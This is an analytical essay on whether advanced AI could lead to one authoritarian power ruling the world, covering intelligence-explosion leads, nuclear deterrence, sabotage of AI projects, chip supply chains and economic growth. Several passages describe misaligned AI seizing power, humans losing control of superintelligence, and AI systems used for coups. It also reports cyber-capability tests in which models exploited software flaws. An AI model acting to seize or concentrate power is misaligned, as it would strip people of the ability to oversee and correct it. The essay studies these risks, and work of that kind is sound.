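# Whether advanced AI would lead to a single authoritarian system covering the whole world

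## What the claim says and what would have to be true

One objection to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that it would lead to a single authoritarian system covering the whole world. The argument usually starts from labour. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people can strike, desert, leak or work badly. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration* by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that ranks world problems for people choosing a career. If AI systems could do such work, a small group could carry out very large projects without first persuading a workforce that they were acceptable. And if one group's systems were far better than everyone else's, that group might be able to impose its will on other countries as well as its own.

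Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how societies could prepare for very fast AI progress, uses a lower bar of performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The difference matters for questions of power because an AI that matches people only at desk work could plan a police operation but would still need human officers, who might refuse to take part.

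Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, which speeds up further progress. The paper's argument for very fast progress is based on growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, its growth rate will largely determine how fast total research effort grows.

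### How people use the claim

People use the claim in three ways, and the amount of it that has to be true differs from one to the next.

Some people offer the claim as a reason not to build AGI. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of a longer work against building AGI, warns that a few private companies could concentrate power, perhaps more than nation states do, and that mass surveillance and the collapse of trust in elections could end democracy where it now exists. The chapter describes four ways a race to AGI could end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one party wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. If one party won, a single human ruler could emerge. The chapter treats this as possible in principle but implausible, because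 rival governments, some with nuclear weapons, would attack before they accepted it, and concludes that the race ends in catastrophic war or with AI in charge. The risk of a human world dictatorship may still be a reason not to build AGI, since even a modest chance of a terrible outcome can count against building something.

Others use the claim to argue that serious dangers would remain even if developers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Many people who expect superintelligence think that aligned AI would solve the remaining problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disagrees, and lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers that would remain. This argument does not depend on any particular probability. It requires only that a tyrant could own a perfectly obedient AI, which would be more useful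 to a tyrant because it obeyed.

The claim also appears as a warning against controlling AI at world level. In an article on totalitarian regimes that might last for millennia, 80,000 Hours says that monitoring and enforcement across borders may be necessary to stop people from misusing dangerous technology, but that a totalitarian movement could capture the institutions that do the monitoring. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the article cites, is particularly concerned about governments that accept widespread surveillance out of fear of catastrophe. This warning is in tension with the case for not building AGI. Keep The Future Human holds that peacefully stopping the race between countries would take unprecedented international coordination, and a body strong enough to provide it is the sort that Caplan fears. Someone who takes world tyranny seriously therefore has to weigh the risk that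 unrestrained AI development would lead to it against the risk that restraining AI would. 80,000 Hours says it does not know how to make that trade-off.

None of these writers says that AI is certain to produce a world dictatorship, so the claim that it "would" is stronger than what its more careful proponents defend. 80,000 Hours lists several ways power might stay spread out. The intelligence explosion might never start, or might stall early enough for those behind to catch up, and commercial competition might keep good models available to many groups.

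### Four conditions

The claim has three conditions. One power would have to stand above all others (unity), rule in an authoritarian way, and have effective control in every place (reach). If the system also survived for a very long time (persistence), the result would be lock-in, meaning that far fewer long-run outcomes would remain likely than before. 80,000 Hours divides the path to lasting totalitarianism a little differently, into emergence, domination and entrenchment. Its "domination" stage covers both being the strongest power and controlling people, though a power can do one without the other.

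Authoritarian rule is rule that the people living under it cannot remove or effectively check. Every country could be authoritarian without a single system governing them all. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, classes every country before 1849 as an autocracy because voting rights were so limited, but nobody ruled the whole world then. If every democracy fell tomorrow, there would be well over a hundred separate authoritarian governments, many of them hostile to one another. One successful AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by relying on AI systems instead of many human supporters, would not unite the world either. 80,000 Hours says that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so a group that captured one might still be far from controlling everything.

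A unified world order can also exist without tyranny. The standard term for such an order is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough to include cases with no government. If all advanced societies came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code spread whose followers gave preference to one another and could detect cheats, the resulting coordination could count as a singleton. All versions can solve global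 coordination problems, such as arms races.

A singleton thus has unity, considerable reach and at least the beginnings of persistence, but it need not be authoritarian. It differs from a global hegemon, which is a state, company, coalition or world body stronger than all the others combined. A hegemon might be unable to stop a nuclear-armed rival from threatening it, in which case it would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

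If the hegemon were a democracy, whether the world had authoritarian rule would depend on what the hegemon did abroad as well as on its constitution. If it left other countries to govern themselves, the authoritarian condition would not be met. If it gave orders to people who had no vote in its elections and no court to appeal to, its rule over them would be authoritarian by the definition above, however free its own citizens were.

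Totalitarian rule is authoritarian rule that also seeks to control private life, belief and association. 80,000 Hours describes its distinctive feature as the complete, enforced subservience of the whole population to the state, maintained by mass violence, intrusive policing and an official ideology. The claim about AI requires only authoritarian rule, so evidence that total control of thought is impractical would count against a totalitarian world state but not against one that is merely unaccountable.

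Reach is the share of people and territory over which a ruler can detect disobedience and enforce orders. A world ruler whose armies could defeat any rival might still have little reach, collecting tribute from a few capitals without knowing what happened in most villages. A ruler can also have wide reach in one matter and none in others. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that acts as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as security, and is almost undetectable in daily life. People under it could not build a rival weapon anywhere on earth, but could otherwise live much as they liked. Whether that counts as a world tyranny depends partly on how the term is defined, but few people who raise the objection to AI have it in mind.

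Finally, a regime could meet the first three conditions but collapse after twenty years, which would be a catastrophe without lock-in. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of its people, and the Nazis held Germany for twelve. Bostrom gives a reason to think a world regime would be harder to remove. When a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run societies nearby serve as a model for reformers. A world regime would have no neighbours, so none of these remedies would be available.

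The chance of the whole claim is the chance of unity, multiplied by the chance of authoritarian rule given unity, multiplied by the chance of reach given both. If each were one half (a figure chosen only for illustration), the claim would have a one-in-eight chance. Lock-in, which also requires the system to persist, would have a one-in-sixteen chance if the chance of persistence were also one half. One condition can hold without another, but they are not statistically independent. A ruler without rivals need not fear invasion, and a ruler who can watch everyone has less to fear from revolt, so multiplying estimates as if the conditions were independent could put the chance of lock-in far too low. It could also put the chance too high, because a world body that states set up by treaty would probably begin with checks on its power, which makes authoritarian rule less likely on that route,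 at least at the start.

### Human rulers and AI rulers

Scenarios also differ in who gives the orders. In some, a head of state, a general or a company's executives rule through AI systems that obey them. In others, AI systems that no human controls take power, or people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. The objection about a world authoritarian system normally concerns human rulers. The two dangers are related. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the same dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let the people in charge of AI do so. However, the remedies differ, because better alignment reduces the risk of an AI takeover but does little by itself to stop a human who commands the systems. An AI takeover might not produce authoritarian rule in the ordinary sense, since AI systems indifferent to people could ignore or kill them without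 governing them.

Some cases fall between the two. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who tries to solve the problem of succession by directing an AI to keep pursuing his goals after his death, with full control of the military and the surveillance apparatus. The AI would then be pursuing a human's goals without any living human in control.

### The starting point in 2026

No country today produces close to all of the world's economic output. The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates, with $32.64 trillion of a world total of just over $128 trillion, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts for 2026 charted in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). That is about 25.5%, slightly above the quarter that 80,000 Hours gave as the most any country earns. China follows with about 17%. China leads at purchasing power parity, a measure that corrects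 for lower prices in poorer countries. On that measure, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6% of world output in 2025, the United States 14.6% and India 8.2%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the world's output in 2025 at about $118 trillion at market rates and about $210 trillion at purchasing power parity. Market rates are the better guide to what a government can buy abroad, and purchasing power parity to the labour and goods it can command at home.

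To produce more than all other countries combined at market exchange rates, the United States would have to almost triple its output while theirs stayed the same. 80,000 Hours assumes about this much growth in a hypothetical scenario where the American economy triples by 2035 and other nations stagnate. On the 2026 figures, this would raise the American share of world output to just over half. Output is only a rough proxy for power, and a country with nuclear weapons can still deter one with a much larger economy.

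Most people already live under authoritarian rule. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's ratings by scholars and country experts to count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The autocracies hold 74% of the world's people.

| Type of government | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy (fair elections, plus courts and legislatures that check the executive) | 31 | 7% |
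| Electoral democracy (free and fair elections, weaker checks) | 56 | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy (elections that fall short of free and fair) | 57 | 46% |
| Closed autocracy (no vote for national leaders or legislators) | 35 | 28% |

The line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy is blurred. Nord and colleagues put the possible range at 74 to 95 democracies and 84 to 105 autocracies, and two populous countries, Indonesia and Mexico, fall just on the autocratic side. The opposition can sometimes still win in such countries, so 74% probably overstates the share of people who live under a government they cannot remove. The direction of change is clearer, with the autocratic share rising from 50% in 2005 to 74%. Our World in Data, using the same classification, finds that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. Such totals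 depend heavily on a few very large countries, such as India, which has 1.4 billion people.

For the claim about AI, the world average matters less than the government of whichever state might become dominant. In this classification, China is a closed autocracy, and the United States dropped from a liberal democracy to an electoral one in 2025. Nord and colleagues find that V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the American executive fell by a third in that one year, while the measures of elections held steady.

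## How one power could gain military superiority over all others

No state today can disarm all the others. An American attack on Russia or China, for example, would put American cities at risk of nuclear retaliation. One power could gain military superiority over all others only if something removed this threat. People who expect AI to remove it usually imagine an intelligence explosion that would give the leader what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

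### The steps of the argument

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, one of which it calls the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect the first actor that builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They expect this to happen through an intelligence explosion, in which the pace of progress would depend on the quality of the best available systems. A developer whose systems were slightly better than its rivals' would improve them slightly faster, so its lead would grow. Shortages of computing power or energy might slow the work, though adherents expect AI to ease them, for example by designing faster chips.

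The leader would next put its research capacity into weapons. The possibilities that Amadori and colleagues list include missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear retaliation, cyberattacks that could disable it completely, new biological weapons, coordinated swarms of drones, and automated factories that could mass-produce military equipment. With such an advantage, the leader could destroy its rivals' forces, or threaten to, while suffering little damage itself. It would probably demand that they shut down their own AI programmes, because a second superintelligence would be their best chance of recovering.

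MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe a similar end state. They think the first project to build superintelligence might quickly raise an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. It might also plan so much better than its opponents that it could manoeuvre them into doing what it wanted without fighting. They call this speculative, and say its likelihood depends on the intelligence explosion's speed (how fast AI capabilities improve), scale (how long the fast improvement lasts, and so how capable the systems become) and concentration (how far the project can go without relying on anyone outside it).

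A small lead grows only if the leader improves its systems faster than rivals can copy them. Technological diffusion, the spread of a technology by sale, copying, leaks or theft, works against this, so the speed of improvement matters most at this stage. Developing weapons that made existing armed forces useless would require AI far better than the best human engineers. If progress stopped at AI only somewhat better than them, the leader might have better missiles and drones than its rivals, an advantage like the one rich countries already hold over poor ones. To disarm the rest of the world, the leader would need its own supply of chips and machinery, because foreign suppliers would have a chance to stop the project.

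The argument also assumes that the operators can keep control of superintelligent systems. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace of progress but expect humans to lose control, in which case no state would dominate the others. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work but not to produce any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others.

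MacAskill and Hadshar consider a private company the least likely leader, because its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force once the company is clearly becoming too powerful. A government's own project has no such authority above it, so foreign states would have to provide much of the check on it.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

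Suppose that the leader is L months ahead and that capability doubles every d months, where capability means the amount of useful research that a developer's systems can do in a month. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). For a few illustrative values this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
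| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |

If AI developers' capabilities double every year, a developer six months ahead can do about 40% more than its rival. Companies in ordinary industries compete despite differences of that size. If capabilities double every month, the same lead lets the developer do 64 times as much.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Improvements made after the main training add perhaps another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. The paper puts the combined growth at more than 30-fold a year, doubling about every two and a half months. At that rate, a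 six-month lead gives a more than fivefold advantage. Leads of several months have been common in recent years without giving anyone military dominance, so a fivefold advantage on this measure evidently does not give a fivefold advantage in power.

If the doubling time for capability stays the same, the leader stays ahead by the same multiple. The dominance argument requires the doubling time to shrink as AI takes over the research. In a simplified example, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before it. The rival follows the same path six months behind. After 18 months the leader has doubled its capability twice and the rival once, which puts the leader ahead by a factor of two. After 22.5 months the leader has reached 16 times the level at which both began and the rival 3.4 times, a factor of almost five. About three weeks later the factor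 is almost nine, although the rival is still only six months behind.

Doubling times cannot keep shrinking forever, because chips, electricity or new ideas would eventually run short. The rival would reach the same ceiling six months after the leader. A larger explosion would put the leader further ahead, but the leader would have only those six months to use its advantage. To gain lasting dominance, it would have to stop the rival within that time.

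The formula leaves out the steps between a discovery and a working weapon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the last hundred years had happened ten times faster, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. A country six months ahead would have been almost ready to test its bomb when its rival discovered fission. But the example assumes that everything speeds up tenfold, including the construction of the huge plants that made the bomb's uranium and plutonium. The paper expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

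Engineers would have to test a new weapon, factories produce it in quantity, and armed forces learn to use it. Cyberweapons are the main exception because their owner can copy them almost at once, so a short lead would probably give an advantage there first. Thousands of missile interceptors or millions of drones would take longer to produce, and rivals might notice the factories being built.

### How large the leads are

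Nobody has a good measure of how much military advantage AI gives one country over another, but several organisations measure how far apart the models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top-scoring model came from OpenAI in April 2025, xAI in July, OpenAI in August, Google in November, OpenAI in December, Google in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March. The lead changed hands six times in eleven months. Four of those changes were by about a point or less, well within the margins of error, so no company had a clear lead for much of the time.

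All these companies are American. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If the American government merged these companies' efforts into one project, the country's lead over China would matter more than the companies' small and unstable leads over one another.

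Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also limit a leader's advantage, because rivals can use them without permission. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its scale, since January. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the gap at three months and 7 points. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months before.

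Cyber capability bears more directly on war. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks of varying difficulty and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the network attack. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the much larger jumps that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

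Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, had not repeated them by July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choosing on the target. The strongest American models did this for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did it for none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for those American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could disable a well-guarded military system.

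The apparent size of a lead depends heavily on the test used. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar overall to an American one released six months earlier. GLM-5.2's scores are close to those of Mythos Preview on some tests and differ widely on others.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
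| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

A test can't separate two models that both answer nearly every question correctly, which may be why reports from late 2026 disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is growing or shrinking. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) covers a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trail by only 3%, down from about 15% earlier in the year. The estimate compares a score of 81.1 with one of 83.4 on a single set of tests. Lags measured in months look larger. CAISI had already put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American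 chips* gives six and a half months for the best Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) harder. Nobody can convert a two-point difference near the top of a scale into months, so the lags are the better guide, and most of them are somewhat more than half a year.

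These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers hold some capabilities back. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with certain safeguards switched off. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so a rival government could not get the full cyber capability just by buying access. Epoch's data also list an unreleased mathematics system at Google DeepMind, with no score. A developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have reason to release less than it does now, and rivals might then be unable to judge the real gap from public scores.

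Computing power could also widen the gap, because a developer with more chips can run more copies of the same AI system. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If AI systems came to do most of the research, that advantage might matter more than a six-month lead in the quality of the systems. However, the American chips are divided among several competing companies.

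The measured leads in AI do not settle whether one power could gain military dominance. At roughly the present pace of progress, a rival half a year behind would match each new system before the leader could equip an army with the system's inventions. If AI capabilities doubled every few weeks, a half-year lead would be a much greater advantage, provided that the leader could also build and deploy weapons at that speed.

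### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could still destroy the attacker's cities. The major nuclear powers keep many of these weapons on submarines or mobile launchers, which are hard to find. To disarm such a country, another power would have to locate the weapons, prevent the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

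AI might help search satellite images and sonar recordings for faint signs of a launcher, and look for flaws in the networks that carry orders. Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks that a sufficiently large AI lead would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

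To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker needs almost complete success. If a country has 100 hidden warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37% (0.99^100), so at least one would probably survive. Even at 99.9% per warhead, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. A government has a strong reason not to attack at those odds, because a single surviving warhead could destroy one of its cities.

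In reality the chances are not independent, which could help either side. A single breakthrough might expose every submarine, or a single intrusion might block every order to fire. But if the attacker made one mistaken assumption about how the submarines hide, the whole fleet could survive untouched, and the attacker could not rehearse the full operation. The defender would also have AI, perhaps six months behind the attacker's, and could use it to make better decoys or find the flaws in its own networks. The defender could also put its forces on higher alert or delegate authority to fire, which would make a surprise attack harder and an accidental war more likely.

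How quickly superintelligence could give one power military superiority depends largely on whether the limiting factor is intelligence or physical equipment. If the data navies already collect contains signs of submarines that humans have failed to recognise, superintelligence might find a rival's fleet within days. If finding it requires new sensors across large areas of ocean, the leading power would first have to manufacture and place them. Nobody outside the navies concerned knows enough to say which is true, and the navies may not know either.

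A leading power might also gain a good deal without disarming its rivals, through a series of demands or attacks that are each too small to be worth a nuclear war. Nuclear threats are most credible in answer to invasion or a nuclear attack. A government might not start a nuclear war over a cyberattack that wrecked one of its data centres, or over a demand to limit how many chips it buys. The rivals would still have their nuclear weapons, though, and could set a limit on what they would concede.

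Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A leading power that could not overcome the other nuclear-armed states might still dominate many countries without nuclear weapons. This would give it a large sphere of influence, but not the control of the whole world that the claim requires.

### Sabotage of the leading project

Rivals could act against a leading state before it had superior weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a state which saw another making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the attempt. It could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. If every government expected sabotage, none would gain much by racing for dominance. The paper calls this stand-off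 "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

MacAskill and Hadshar's reasoning partly supports this. They expect that countries outside the leading project would become more willing to steal model weights (the trained parameters), cut corners on safety or attack physically if they thought the project might end up ruling them. They also mention a milder form of pressure, in which other countries credibly threaten war to get access to the weights. That would restore the balance by spreading the technology instead of destroying it.

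Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be as reliable as the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual, and governments have not agreed on the point at which a research programme becomes a bid for dominance. A state that struck too early would start a war over an ordinary commercial project, but if it waited for proof, the leading state might already be able to defend itself. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would also mean attacking a nuclear power, so the leading state might not believe the threat.

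Sabotage might also delay a project without stopping it. The leader would still have its researchers and copies of its models, and could move its work underground or spread it over many sites. Supporters of the idea can reply that very large data centres use too much electricity to hide easily, and that repeated delays of a few months might be enough, since the rivals are only about half a year behind. A project that runs in a few large data centres depends on fewer outsiders, but it is also easier to sabotage because its enemies have fewer targets to hit.

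Speed would make all these decisions harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which events move ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to reply to the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that the government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. In a fast intelligence explosion, governments that relied on MAIM would have a similarly short time to detect a bid for dominance, agree on what it meant and choose a response. They might fail to act, or they might attack a project that posed no such threat.

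### The chip supply chain

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, expected the ability to build powerful AI applications to become increasingly diffuse. They wrote that AI lacked the choke points that help governments control nuclear technology, and that data and computing power were widely available to companies large and small. Models have since spread much as they expected, with open-weight versions a few months behind the best closed ones, but computing power at the frontier has not. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory is the binding constraint on Chinese developers, and that China's abundant electricity cannot make up for the shortage.

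The United States relies on other countries for advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's supply, using machines from the Netherlands that contain German optics. South Korean companies make much of the memory, and Japan supplies materials and equipment. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that other countries could preserve a balance of power by threatening to withhold essential components from a leading country that refused to share its AI models.

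A threat to cut off the supply of new chips takes time to work, because the chips already installed keep running. An intelligence explosion that took only a few months might be over before the shortage had much effect. The threat would be much more effective against a slow explosion, or against a leader that needed large numbers of new chips for robots and weapons. The leader might use AI to design its own chips and machines, but it would still have to build the factories, which normally takes years.

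The threat also depends on the suppliers staying outside the leading project. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are all American allies, and MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a multilateral project could include the whole supply chain. Such a project would have more hard power than the United States alone and fewer potential opponents, so outsiders would find it harder to check. Its members could still check one another, so one country would be less likely to dominate, even if the group as a whole were more likely to.

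### Defeating a state and governing its people

Amadori and colleagues note that some proponents of the dominance doctrine want the winner to stop well short of ruling other states. Aschenbrenner proposes that, once an American victory in the AI race is clear, the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept a ban on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in their affairs. The United States would then have supremacy over other states, which would continue to govern their own people.

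Military superiority does not by itself give a country control of a population. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It had few bombs at first, its government did not want to conquer the Soviet Union, and it could not stop Soviet scientists from building their own bomb. In 2001 the United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in about two months. They then spent almost twenty years supporting a replacement government, which collapsed in August 2021 as they withdrew. The Taliban never had the advantage in open battle, but they could survive in places where the government's officials could not collect taxes, settle disputes or protect informants.

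A victor with superintelligence could enforce some orders from a distance. Large data centres and missile factories are visible from the air, so it could ban them and destroy any that appeared. Enforcing a tax or a ban on political meetings would be much harder without people or machines in thousands of towns, or cooperative local rulers. AI surveillance and robot police might eventually provide the local control that past occupiers lacked, but they would require equipment and information that defeating an army does not provide.

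Amadori and colleagues observe that even a state that won an AI race might become unstable at home. Some of the officials and executives who controlled the winning systems could use them to stage a coup.

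## How one country could outgrow the rest of the world economically

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone if its economy grew until all the others were tiny beside it. Tom Davidson argues this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would go to war to stop the leader, and calls his conclusions tentative.

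### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grew at 2% a year it would still be eight times as large a century from now.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country today can use its income to buy more machines, but not to increase the number of people available to run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues that in the past, the supply of human labour eventually limited output, however many machines people accumulated. If factories could build robots that did the work of people, a country could use its output to add more labour, which would produce more output. Some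 of that output would go into research on better robots. The growth rate would then rise over time, which economists call superexponential growth.

Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

where Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that k is 0.01 and that two economies start at 60 and 40, with no trade or copying between them.

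| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 1.65 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If the larger economy began by growing at 3% a year, one unit of t would be 20 years, and that economy would reach 98% of total output after 33 years and pass 99% shortly afterwards. The equation implies infinite output for the larger economy at about t = 1.67, so it can hold only until growth reaches physical limits.

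The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 0.83 units of time behind. Like a fixed lag in AI during an intelligence explosion, this delay creates a larger gap as growth speeds up. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's, or more than 99% of the two combined.

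For one country to outgrow the others, growth would have to keep accelerating, and each country's growth would have to depend mainly on its own size. If robots doubled output in both economies every year and the rate never rose, the ratio between them would stay at 60 to 40. Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of automating essentially all work, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. A higher but steady rate would be enough to transform the world economy, but not for one country to outgrow the others.

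### Trade between the other countries

Countries that trade freely grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so Davidson imagines it growing alone while all other countries, which produce the other 75%, form a trading bloc. With k at 0.01 again, the United States falls behind the bloc, and its share of world output drops from 25% to 10% at t = 1 and to about 1% at t = 1.3.

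This result depends on the other countries trading with one another. If the 75% were split among five economies of 15% each that did not trade, the United States would have about 85% of world output by t = 3.9. A leader could therefore gain by dividing its rivals. If they keep trading with one another, it needs more than half of world output at the start.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI might take a country past half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US 72% of the total. The same increase would give China two thirds. The comparison with Britain is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far below half of world output, and multiplying a 1% share by eight is much easier than overtaking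 the rest of the world combined.

An alliance is a more plausible candidate because it would not need such a rise. Davidson puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. Together they make up 50.5%, so the alliance would lose its majority if Japan left. It would also have dozens of governments, so even if it succeeded, the world would not be under one power unless one member came to control the others.

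### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A leader that stopped trading would also lose its foreign suppliers. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML knows. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be very expensive, and imagines it cutting every country's output to a third. A leader that produced more than half of world output before the break would still do so afterward, and could go on to outgrow the others. If output by then doubled every year, or even every week, the leader would soon make up the loss.

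The leading country might not have to accept a fall in output. If everyone knew that it could stop trading with other countries and still outgrow them, it could demand terms of trade that preserved its advantage. It could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a time but never fell.

Whether the leader can outgrow the other countries after a break in trade depends heavily on the assumption that both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose a leader with 55% of world output relies on foreign chipmaking machines and loses two thirds of its output in the break, while the other countries lose only half of theirs. The leader's share drops to 45%, and the other countries are on course to outgrow it.

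### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. AI has spread in the same way, as the short lag between the best models and open-weight ones shows. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made the model easier to reproduce, because it included a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computation to answer a question. Rivals can also train their systems on the outputs of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

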